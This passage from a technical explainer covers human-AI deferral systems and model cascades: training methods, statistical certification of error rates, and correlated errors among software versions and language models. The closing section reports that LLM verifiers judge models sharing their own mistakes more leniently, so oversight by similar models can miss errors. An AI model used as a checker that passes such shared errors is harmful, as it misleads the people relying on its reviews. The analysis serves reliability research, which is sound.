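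Mozannar and Sontag tested this on 200 synthetic data sets of that kind. Joint training beat separate training by an average of 6.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1), but only in a setting that made the classifier disregard examples the expert gets right. In settings that kept these examples, it did no better than separate training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the gain over separate training averaged 1 point with the full training data but almost 8 points (70.1% against 62.3%) with only 2,000 examples.

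Another of their experiments shows why accuracy alone is a poor way to compare such systems. They simulated an expert by drawing from the labels that real people had given the pictures. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% accuracy and handed on 48% of the pictures, while the separately trained one reached 95.1% and handed on 21%. The extra 1.2 points of accuracy came with 28 more hand-overs per 100 pictures, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 23 times as bad as a hand-over. Training had put no penalty on hand-overs. With a realistic penalty, both systems would have handed on less, and the gap between them might have been different.

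Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, calculate how much accuracy separate training can lose in the worst case. They measure the richness of a type of model by its VC dimension, the largest number of data points that it can label in every possible way. If the classifier's dimension is d_H and the deferral rule's is d_R, the worst-case loss is at least 1/(d_H + 1). It is at most d_R/d_H if the developer picks the best-suited types of model with those dimensions. For a classifier of dimension 10, some combination of data and expert makes separate training at least 9 percentage points worse. For a classifier of dimension 1,000 and a rule of dimension 10, the lower and upper bounds are 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so they may lose little from separate training when data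 are plentiful.

Separate training also makes better use of scarce data. Joint training needs cases labelled with both the right answer and the expert's answer, and few experts will label a whole training set. A separately trained classifier can also learn from cases that have only the right answer. Charusaie and colleagues show that the extra data can outweigh the advantage of joint training, provided the model can represent the best possible classifier.

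### What exact optimisation adds

The proof for the smooth substitute assumes a model that can represent any function, and real models are more limited. Mozannar and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the classifier and the rule each draw a straight boundary. They prove that even if some pair makes no errors, no fast algorithm can reliably find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss unless NP = RP, which few complexity theorists believe. A straight-line classifier on its own is easy to find when a perfect one exists, so the difficulty comes from choosing both boundaries at once.

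For data sets of moderate size, they minimise the actual number of errors instead of the substitute. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with commercial software. Two yes-or-no variables for each training case record whether the system hands it on and whether the classifier gets it wrong.

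On synthetic data where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, this exact method reached 11.2%. The best earlier method, Mozannar and Sontag's substitute, reached 21.4%, and a new substitute that is much faster than the exact method reached 17.8%. A large part of the earlier method's error therefore came from the optimisation, not the data. The exact method's error above the 7.5% minimum comes mostly from learning from a sample, here of 1,000 cases.

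Results on real data are much closer together. Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods, leaving out the exact one, on nine tasks with human labels, including hate speech, chest X-rays and noisy photographs. Separate training, which they recommend trying first because it is simple and often does well, was less accurate on six of the nine tasks than an even simpler method, a threshold on the classifier's confidence that ignores the human. The margins were at most 1.7 points, and four of the six tasks used versions of the same 1,200 photographs, so this is weak evidence for either method. The results do suggest that the benefit of modelling the human depends on the expert's strengths being clearly different from the classifier's, which is how researchers usually design synthetic experts.

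### Information that only the human has

A person can outperform the best possible classifier only by knowing something missing from the classifier's input, such as a patient's history. But the rule for handing cases on usually uses the same input, so it cannot identify the cases where the person's extra knowledge will help.

Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right about a certain kind of X-ray. The doctor is 95% likely to be right if the patient's record contains a relevant earlier illness and 60% likely otherwise, and half the records contain one. Given only the image, the doctor's chance of being right is 77.5%, so a rule based on the image leaves all these cases to the model, and 80% of the results are right. A rule that also used the record would hand on the half with the earlier illness and get 87.5% right, a gain that training on images can't provide because it depends on information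 in the record.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rule without the human's information has an unavoidable loss of this kind whenever that information changes who is more likely to be right. Even a rule with all the human's information has to be calibrated finely enough to pick out exactly the cases on which the human is better. The more specialised the human's knowledge, the more of it the rule must contain, until the system could nearly do without the human. In the X-ray example, though, the rule would need only a flag that the record mentions an illness, not the doctor's knowledge of that illness.

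### The no-free-lunch theorem

With enough data on both parties, then, a system can learn when to hand a case on. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, without that much data, no sensible formula for combining the parties' calibrated probabilities is safe in general.

They consider a yes-or-no question on which two or more agents, human or artificial, each give a calibrated probability of "yes". A collaboration strategy is a fixed function that turns these probabilities into a yes or no. They call a strategy reliable if, for every distribution of cases and every set of calibrated agents, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. They call it non-collaborative if it follows the same agent whenever all the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. (If that agent's probability is exactly one half, the strategy must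 always give the same answer.) They prove that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

A reliable strategy only has to match the worst member of the team, but a natural strategy can fail to meet even this low standard. The following invented example uses the construction in the proof to show how. A model and a radiologist each give a probability of disease for 82 scans.

| Scans | Model's probability | Radiologist's probability | Truth |
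|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 20% | healthy |
| 36 | 90% | 100% | disease |
| 1 | 100% | 20% | disease |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | healthy |
| 36 | 100% | 90% | disease |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | disease |

The model and the radiologist are both calibrated. The model gives a 90% probability of disease to 40 scans, of which 36 show disease, and 20% to five scans, of which one does. The radiologist's estimates have the same totals. Each alone makes five errors: four healthy patients at 90% and one sick patient at 20%. Following whoever is more confident produces eight errors, because this strategy follows the 90% estimate on all eight healthy scans. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55% on those scans and produces the same eight errors. Of the scans that the model puts at 90%, 90% show disease, but none of those that the radiologist puts at 20% do.

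A cascade with a confidence threshold is also a collaboration strategy in this sense, and it does not always follow the same agent. The theorem therefore implies that if we know only that both stages are calibrated, no threshold short of certainty can guarantee that the cascade is at least as accurate as the worse stage.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every possible setting, so a given cascade may still do well in its own. It also leaves a few ways to get a guarantee. One party can have the final say except when the other is completely certain, since a calibrated probability of 100% is never wrong. A probability of 95% is not enough, and few real scores should be treated as certain. Independent errors would also help, as they do when a jury votes, but nobody can simply assume that a person and a model err independently. The proof covers only yes-or-no questions, fixed strategies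 and plain accuracy. If the measure is squared error, averaging the agents' probabilities is never worse than the worst agent. Peng and colleagues leave open the case of questions with more than two answers.

The most practical solution is to learn how the parties behave together. In the example, past records of both sets of probabilities would show that a 90% paired with a 20% has always meant a healthy patient, and a strategy that used this pattern would make no errors on the 82 scans. Learning to defer relies on the same kind of data. A working system does not collect it automatically, because the receiver sees only the cases that the first stage hands on. To learn how the receiver would do on the rest, the operator has to send it a random sample of them and find out the right answers.

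## Statistical guarantees for a cascade

An operator who has a rule for handing cases on still needs to know how many of the answers the system accepts will be wrong. Several methods use a set of labelled cases to give a guarantee such as "at most 10% of the accepted answers are wrong, with 90% confidence". These cases, called the calibration set, must be separate from the models' training data. Despite its name, the set does not make the confidence scores calibrated. The methods assume exchangeability, meaning that future cases arise in the same way as those in the calibration set, so that the order of the cases carries no information. They assume nothing about the models, so the guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores lower coverage.

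### How many cases a claim takes

Suppose the operator fixes a threshold in advance, and a stage accepts n calibration cases and gets k of them wrong. The observed error rate, k/n, could be lower than the true rate by chance. The exact binomial bound allows for this by taking the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases has a probability of at least δ. The operator sets δ to the tolerated probability that the bound falls below the true error rate, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

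If the true error rate is R, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − R)ⁿ. For R = 1%, this probability first falls below 5% at n = 299, so the operator needs 299 accepted cases without an error to claim an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the sample contains one error, the required number rises to 473, and with two errors it is 628. To claim an error rate of at most 0.1% with the same confidence, the operator needs 2,995 cases without an error.

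The 299 cases must all be accepted cases, so a stage with 50% coverage needs about 600 labelled cases. The same bound requires fewer cases at a lower confidence level. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) studies when a simple model can safely replace a complex one, and calculates that 300 accepted cases without a failure support a bound of 0.76% at 90% confidence. In the invented example with 1,000 cases, the model got 16 of its 800 accepted cases wrong, so the observed selective risk is 2.0%, but the 95% bound is 3.0%.

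### Choosing the threshold on the same cases

The figure of 299 applies only to a single threshold fixed in advance. Operators usually want the lowest safe threshold, because it gives the highest coverage, so they try several on the same calibration set. Each unsafe threshold then has its own chance of passing by luck. If ten unsafe thresholds each had a 5% chance of passing and the results were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time.

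One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, which makes every test stricter. Fixed-sequence testing uses the full δ for each test. The operator lists the thresholds before looking at the labels, tests them from the strictest to the most lenient, and stops at the first failure. The system then uses the last threshold that passed. The following invented example has 500 calibration cases, a target of 5% and 95% confidence.

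| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% | pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% | pass |
| 0.85 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | pass |
| 0.80 | 370 | 13 | 3.5% | 5.5% | fail, stop |
| 0.75 | 450 | 14 | 3.1% | 4.8% | not tested |

The operator should use 0.85. Choosing by observed error rate alone would lead to 0.75, because all five rates are below 5%. That threshold would also pass the test on its own, but the operator would lose the guarantee by skipping the failure at 0.80.

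Stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe threshold, one whose true error rate is above the target, to at most δ, however long the list is. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. Kotte (2026) notes in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that this holds even if the error rate does not rise steadily as the threshold falls.

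The argument depends on the order in which thresholds are tested. Uddin and colleagues test from the most lenient threshold to the strictest, accept the first that passes, and cite fixed-sequence testing as the justification. But they keep testing after a failure, so each unsafe threshold they test adds another chance of accepting one by mistake, and the argument no longer applies. Their stated confidence may be too high.

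The list also has to start at a threshold that accepts enough cases. With a 10% target and 90% confidence, a threshold that accepts fewer than 22 cases fails the exact test even if every one is correct, and a failure at the first step ends the search. Kotte considers only thresholds that accept at least 20 cases. This rule uses the scores but not the labels, so it does not weaken the guarantee.

Learn-then-Test is a general form of this approach. As Hou and colleagues describe it, the method hypothesizes that a setting is unsafe and calculates how surprising the calibration results would be if that were true. It keeps a setting only if the results are surprising enough to reject the hypothesis, after correcting for the number of tests. A setting can be a single threshold or a combination of several.

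### Average guarantees and high-probability guarantees

Fixed-sequence testing gives a high-probability guarantee. The probability of drawing a calibration set that leads to a threshold with an error rate above the target is at most δ. Other methods guarantee only that the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets is no higher than the target. If the target is 10%, half the sets could lead to an error rate of 5% and the other half to 15%. An operator has only one calibration set and cannot tell which half it belongs to.

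Conformal risk control gives this weaker, average guarantee. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, m is the number of calibration cases on which the system accepts a wrong answer, and n is the number of all calibration cases, including those it hands on. A fixed setting passes if

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next case as an error. With no errors among 99 cases, the left side is 1/100, so 99 cases are enough for a 1% target. A high-probability guarantee of the same accepted-error risk requires 299 error-free cases at 95% confidence.

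An average guarantee may be enough for a company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems and cares about the total number of errors. A hospital that calibrates one system and uses it for a year has more reason to want a high-probability guarantee.

### Certifying each stage

Every stage of a cascade has a threshold to certify. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) extends fixed-sequence testing to cover all of these thresholds. Its cascade judges which of two texts is better, and an error is a disagreement with the human label. Where several people judged the same pair, the label is the majority view. The judges, from cheapest to most expensive, are Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. If no judge is confident enough, the pair gets no judgement.

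The confidence score comes from a method called Simulated Annotators. The model judges each pair five times, each time after seeing five example judgements by a different person. The score is the average probability it gives to the preferred text. On TL;DR, a data set of summaries of forum posts, the method reduced GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 20 percentage points to 4.

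Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration cases and a 90% confidence level, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases. The table shows their results on TL;DR with a target of 90% agreement.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold of 0.90, as if its score were calibrated | 89.6% | 42.0% |
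| Cascade with the same threshold | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with the lowest threshold whose observed error rate was under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Certified cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows show the value of the binomial bound. The cascade that relied on the observed error rate alone met the target in slightly less than half of the runs. The certified cascade met it in nine out of ten, as guaranteed, with only two points less coverage. GPT-4 made 43.5% of the certified cascade's judgements, and the cheaper models made the rest.

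The saving is smaller than this suggests, because five simulated annotators require five calls per judgement. On ChatArena, a data set of chatbot answers, the certified cascade with five annotators cost 2.8 times as much as judging every pair once with plain GPT-4. With one annotator it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. Most operators would probably prefer the cheaper version.

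The guarantee applies to selective risk, so it does not cover the 44.3% of TL;DR pairs that got no judgement. Those pairs are probably harder for people too. On ChatArena, human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on pairs the cascade left unjudged, compared with 90% on the pairs it judged. A person who takes over the unjudged pairs will therefore disagree with the majority more often than usual.

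The paper's appendix shows how the stages' guarantees combine. The operator calibrates the first judge on the whole calibration set, then the second on the cases that the first would pass on, and then the third on the cases that remain. Each stage must meet the same target, but the allowed probability that its guarantee is false is only a third of that for the whole cascade. For 90% confidence overall, that probability is about 3.3% per stage.

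The cascade's selective risk is a weighted average of the stages' selective risks, so it can't be higher than the worst of them, and the cascade meets the target if all three stages do. The chance that at least one stage fails is at most the sum of the three separate chances, which is 10%. This limit, called the union bound, holds even if the stages tend to fail together.

Testing each stage separately requires a larger calibration set. For a target error rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the allowed 5% chance of a false guarantee is split across three stages, about 1.7% each. Each stage then needs 408 accepted cases without an error, or 1,224 in total, compared with 299 for a single test of the whole cascade. But the single test is valid only if the operator has already fixed all the thresholds using other data.

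The proof also has a small gap. It treats the cases that reach the second judge as a fresh sample, although some of their labels helped set the first judge's threshold. The effect is probably minor, since the cascade met its target slightly more often than guaranteed. An operator can avoid the problem by using separate calibration cases for each stage.

### Dividing an error budget among the stages

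Sun and colleagues take that precaution in CompCRC, their method for certifying a cascade. They also control accepted-error risk instead of selective risk. Accepted-error risk is a sum over the stages, so the operator can set a limit for the whole cascade and divide it among the stages.

The method splits the labelled data into three parts. The operator uses the first to construct candidate budgets and thresholds, the second to choose the candidate with the lowest cost per right answer, and the third to certify that candidate, with its thresholds fixed beforehand. Each stage has its own certification set of n examples. The operator runs the whole cascade on this set and counts the wrong answers that the stage accepts, m. The stage passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within its budget. If any stage fails, the operator uses a fallback policy chosen in advance instead of the cascade.

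The check gave the following results on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, with a total budget of 45%. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Stage | Certification cases (n) | Wrong answers accepted (m) | (m + 1)/(n + 1) | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 318 | 81 | 25.7% | 26.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 318 | 40 | 12.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 384 | 7 | 2.1% | 5.5% |

The proof that the budgets add up has two steps, and the first concerns a single stage. We pool the stage's n certification cases with one future case and count a loss of 1 for each case on which the stage accepts a wrong answer. We then leave out any one of the n + 1 cases and apply the check to the other n. The check adds 1 to the total loss of those n cases, and the omitted case's loss is at most 1. So if the check passes, the total loss of all n + 1 cases, divided by n + 1, is within the budget. Because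 the cases are exchangeable, the future case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss, counted as zero whenever the check fails, is within the stage's budget.

The second step is to add up the expected losses from the stages. The operator uses the cascade only if every stage passes, and this requirement cannot increase the expected loss from any stage. Only one stage can accept a given case, so the total expected loss is at most the sum of the stages' budgets. The proof holds even if the stages make errors on the same cases.

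However, counting failed checks as zero loss makes the guarantee weaker than it may seem. Suppose a cascade's true accepted-error risk is 2% and the target is 1%. With 99 certification cases and a single check, the cascade passes if it makes no errors, which happens 13.5% of the time. The average loss is 0.135 × 2%, or about 0.27%, which is within the target. But whenever the cascade passes, the operator uses a system with twice the permitted risk. The theorem does not bound the risk of a cascade given that it has passed. With the binomial test on 299 cases, the same cascade would pass only 0.2% of the time.

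A budget of 45% is also very loose. The next table compares the certified cascade with two of its models, each used alone. Each cell gives accuracy on 300 test questions and cost relative to a simple routing method.

| Data set | GLM-4-9B alone | Certified cascade | Qwen3-14B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.0%, cost 1.10 | 83.3%, cost 1.29 | 88.3%, cost 3.14 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.7%, cost 1.05 | 75.3%, cost 1.11 | 91.7%, cost 3.00 |
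| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 69.3%, cost 1.07 | 65.0%, cost 1.11 | 75.0%, cost 3.06 |

The strongest model, Qwen3-14B, was more accurate than the cascade but cost almost three times as much. The middle model, GLM-4-9B, was both more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on all three data sets. Its lead was only five questions on MMLU, which could be chance, but 34 on GSM8K. Its error rates of 13% to 31% were also far below 45%, so an operator could probably have certified it alone at that level. The guarantee does not require a cascade to be better than the models in it.

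Among budgets tested in steps of five percentage points, the smallest that passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag. Checking each stage separately can reject a cascade whose total is well within budget. On GSM8K with a budget of 25%, the three statistics added up to 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the last stage's statistic was 3.12% and its share of the budget was 3.07%. It would have passed with one fewer wrong answer. However, separate checks show the operator which stage caused the failure.

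Accepted-error risk excludes fallback answers, but this hardly affects the certified cascade, which used the fallback for only three of the 900 test questions. Route-Gated CompCRC, the variant mentioned earlier, has no certificate. On MMLU, its accepted-error risk was 9.3%, but its total error was 13.3%.

### A cascade that ends with an expert

The telecom system of Hou and colleagues sends the hardest questions to a human expert. Each question goes first to a small model close to the user, and some then go to a larger model in a data centre. The system scores each model's knowledge of the subject and its confidence in the answer. It estimates knowledge from how much outputs disagree across slightly different versions of the model or prompt. If the small model's knowledge score is too low, the question goes to the larger model. If only its confidence score is too low, the question goes straight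 to the expert, because the wording may be ambiguous. The larger model answers only if both its scores are high enough.

This gives two thresholds to choose. Hou and colleagues try 5 values for the knowledge threshold and 100 for the confidence threshold. Raising the confidence threshold sends more questions to the expert, so for each knowledge threshold, the confidence thresholds can be ordered from strict to lenient. The researchers test the five resulting sequences in that order, each with a fifth of the total allowed probability of a false claim. Among the pairs that pass, they pick the cheapest.

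The experiment used 100 calibration questions, a target error rate of 30% and 95% confidence. A pair of thresholds passes if the system gets at most 14 of the 100 questions wrong. If Hou and colleagues had divided the 5% allowance for false passes among all 500 pairs, the limit would have been 8. They used Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that is looser than the exact binomial one. The exact bound would have raised the limit from 14 to 19, so the choice of test can matter as much as a larger calibration set.

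Over 200 repetitions, the certified thresholds kept the error rate within the target at the promised confidence. Thresholds chosen by observed error rate did so only when the calibration set had more than 200 questions. The measured savings are less informative because the paper assumes that experts cost far more than any model, but in the experiment an expert's answer costs 10, the larger model's 7 and the smaller model's 1.5.

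The guarantee also treats the expert's answer as the truth, so the system's "misalignment rate", as Hou and colleagues call it, is only the accepted-error risk of the two models.

An operator can bound the system's risk without this assumption by freezing the whole system, including the expert, running it on new cases and counting every wrong final result. In the example with 1,000 cases and 46 wrong results, the 95% upper bound on system risk is 5.8%. This is hard in practice because the operator needs correct answers from a source independent of the expert, and the expert has to work under the same conditions as in real use.

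### Targets that no method can certify

Some targets are out of reach regardless of the method. Kotte, in a preprint that combines known statistical tools, gives a simple lower limit on how often a system must abstain. Suppose a model would get a share μ of all cases wrong if it answered everything, and the target for selective risk is α, which is lower than μ. The best possible confidence score would make the system abstain only on wrong answers. Even then, the share of abstentions must be at least

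(μ − α)/(1 − α)

For example, a model that gets 42 of 100 cases wrong has to abstain on at least 36 cases to meet a 10% error target. If it would have gotten all 36 wrong, 6 errors remain among 64 answers, or 9.4%. A larger calibration set or a tighter bound can't lower this minimum number of abstentions. In Kotte's experiments, a model with 3 billion parameters had an average error of 42% when marking names in news text, and one with 72 billion parameters had 24%. For a 10% target, the larger model has to abstain on at least 15.6% of texts. On one set of factual questions, five smaller models had an average error of 80%, which means abstaining on at least 78% of questions to meet the same target.

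Certification is much harder in practice than the lower limit suggests. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The simplest bound certified 51 and the most powerful certified 80. Almost no combinations passed at a 10% target outside the easiest task, extracting data into a fixed format. Relaxing the target to 40% helped, but the best bound still certified only 28% of the combinations for marking names and 13% for answering questions.

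How good the score must be follows from a condition that Uddin and colleagues derive for replacing a complex model with a simple one. If a share π of the simple model's answers is acceptable and the target is α, some threshold must accept good answers at a rate at least

(1 − π)(1 − α)/(πα)

times the rate at which it accepts bad ones. The same algebra applies to right and wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time and has a target of 1% needs a ratio of 11. It could, for instance, accept 55% of its right answers and no more than 5% of its wrong ones. When the target is 5%, the ratio is only about 2.

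For a cascade, μ is the error rate the final automated answers would have if no case went to a person. The lower limit is the smallest share of cases that can go to the last stage. An operator can estimate this share from a small labelled sample before building anything, and compare it with the share the reviewers can handle. In the telecom experiment, the larger model alone had an error rate of about 30%, and for target error rates below that, the certified system sent most questions to the expert.

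### When the cases shift or the target comes late

All of these guarantees, average or high-probability, can fail if future cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Kotte calibrated systems on one data set and used them on another with the same task, for example from news text to social media. In 14 of 16 transfers, the selective risk exceeded the 10% target. A method that adjusts the threshold after every answer also missed the target in 14 of 16, whichever of seven step sizes it used. It did much better when the data changed gradually.

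The failures on new data sets were partly unavoidable, because the models' error rates there were 40% to 84%. Kotte also proves a more general limit for systems that get feedback on whether an answer was right only for the cases they answer. If the cases can change in any way, no such system that sometimes answers can guarantee that its selective risk stays below the target, because it can detect that its answers have become unreliable only after giving some of them. A monitoring method that also received labels for the abstained cases met the target in all 16 transfers, mainly by abstaining where it could not show that answering was safe.

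A cascade may still meet its targets after a mild shift. Jung and colleagues calibrated theirs on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. It still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though coverage at the 85% target was 55.4% instead of 63.2%. No theorem guarantees this result, and all the answers came from the same website. The main experiment doesn't test the effect of shift, because splitting one data set at random makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable.

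The MMLU results of Sun and colleagues seem to contain an accidental shift between the certification and test questions. On the certification sets, the cascade accepted wrong answers in about 40% of cases. At that rate, it should have accepted about 120 wrong answers on the 300 test questions, but it accepted only 50. The difference is far too large to be chance, so the test questions were probably easier. This shift made the cascade look better than its certificate, but the method would not have revealed a shift toward harder questions.

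Hou and colleagues offer a partial repair if the operator can limit the size of the shift. They measure it by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If this distance is at most 5 percentage points, the operator can certify a 25% target and claim 30%. The repair is of little use for strict targets, because claiming 1% under a shift of one point would require certifying 0%. Measuring such a small distance would also take a lot of data from actual use.

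Choosing the target after seeing the results also invalidates these guarantees. An operator who tries a target of 5%, then 10%, then 15%, and reports the first that passes has run several tests, any of which could have passed by luck. Sun and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover a target chosen this way. Yet they seem to have chosen the 45% target for their main comparison after seeing the results. Both of their certified methods passed at 45% on all three data sets, but on MMLU one of them did not pass at any lower target.

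The operator can avoid this problem in two ways. It can list the possible targets in advance and divide the allowed probability of a false claim among them. It can also freeze the thresholds, draw a new sample and report the exact binomial bound, which requires no target. This bound is valid, but the operator cannot choose its value. If the bound is 3% and the customer requires 1%, the operator has to label more cases or improve the cascade, and an improved cascade needs a new calibration set.

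## Errors that the stages share

The guarantees in the previous section add up the stages' errors, which is safe even if the stages fail on the same cases. Multiplying the error rates instead assumes that the stages fail independently. Under that assumption, two checks that each miss 5% of wrong answers would together miss 0.25%. Of 10,000 wrong answers, 500 would get past the first check, and 25 of those would get past the second.

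This assumes that the second check still misses only 5% when it sees nothing but errors that the first check missed. The checks have to be independent, meaning that learning that one failed on a case must not change the probability that the other fails on it. Suppose the 500 remaining errors are subtle and the second check misses 40% of them. Then 200 get through, or 2%, which is eight times the prediction. This can happen even if each check misses exactly 5% of all errors when tested alone. A shared error is one that two stages tend to make on the same case.

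### Why separate work does not make errors independent

Software engineers studied this assumption decades before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces the idea to 1978 and reports that people are trying it again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write.

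Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why such versions can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on case x, which we can think of as the difficulty of the case. Two programmers chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average over all cases is

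P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the squared mean failure rate, which is how often both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is the variance of difficulty. The failures are independent only if this variance is zero, which requires every case to be equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of cases have a difficulty of 1% and the other 10% have a difficulty of 41%. The mean failure rate is 5% and the variance of the difficulty is 0.0144. Two versions therefore both fail on 0.0025 + 0.0144 = 0.0169 of cases, or 1.7%, almost seven times the 0.25% expected if they failed independently. If one version fails on a case, the other fails with a probability of 34%. A majority vote of three versions fails on 3.7% of cases, only a little better than the 5% for a single version. If the failures were independent, the vote would fail on 0.7%.

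### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of the assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

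Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, including two cases on which eight failed. The published test statistic implies that there would have been about 126 cases with at least two failures if the versions had failed independently.

Some of the shared faults were natural mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail with limited precision. More than one programmer forgot a possible arrangement of three points on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault occurred in versions from both universities, so no single teacher or course was the cause. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many joint failures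 came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs.

Voting still helped. According to the reply, groups of three versions failed on 0.004% of cases on average, about 17 times less often than single versions. But if the versions had failed independently, given their individual failure rates, the groups would have failed on only about 0.0001% of cases. An engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

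Critics blamed the development process, and the experiment did use students and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. But a NASA study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics preferred, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude that using different versions can be expected to bring some improvement, but that experts disagree about how much. Anyone evaluating a particular system has to assess how much its versions depend on each other, which Littlewood and his colleagues describe as hard.

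### Two effects in a deferring system

If the first model is wrong but confident, the deferral rule does not pass the case on, so the receiver has no chance to correct the error. The 16 accepted errors in the example with 1,000 cases are of this kind. To remove them, the operator would need a better confidence score or a separate check on the accepted answers, because even a better reviewer would never see these cases.

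Other errors occur on cases that the model does pass on, because these are often hard for the receiver too, as they are for the reviewer in the example. Using a receiver with different strengths or more information could make these cases easier, whereas a better confidence score would not.

An operator may add a verifier, a model that reads each answer and accepts or rejects it. If a rejection sends the case to a stronger model, the verifier is the deferral rule. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the case never reaches the stronger model, so the error remains however good that model is.

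### How similar the errors of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used existing results from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
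|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The excess therefore does not prove that the models have the same internal flaw. But a system that accepts an answer whenever two models agree will accept these errors whatever their cause.

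When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a larger difference on HELM. Two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and the fitted statistical model predicts about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Buying from different companies does not always mean getting different models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

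In a third data set, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also strongly correlated. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings themselves, since one odd rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

These figures do not include how often two models are both wrong, which an operator also needs to know. If both are wrong on 1% of questions and agree on 60% of those, a system that accepts any answer they agree on will accept wrong answers to 0.6% of questions. If both are wrong on 20% and the agreement rate is the same, it will accept wrong answers to 12%.

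*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), uses a measure that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form, it is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree by chance on 82%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 91%, the measure is their agreement above chance divided by the most it could be, or 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. A value of zero means the models agree only as often as independent models would. The full version, called CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

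Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether 39 models had answered open-ended questions correctly, without showing the judges the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A verifier with this bias would be most lenient towards models that share its errors, and so could miss the errors it is meant to catch.

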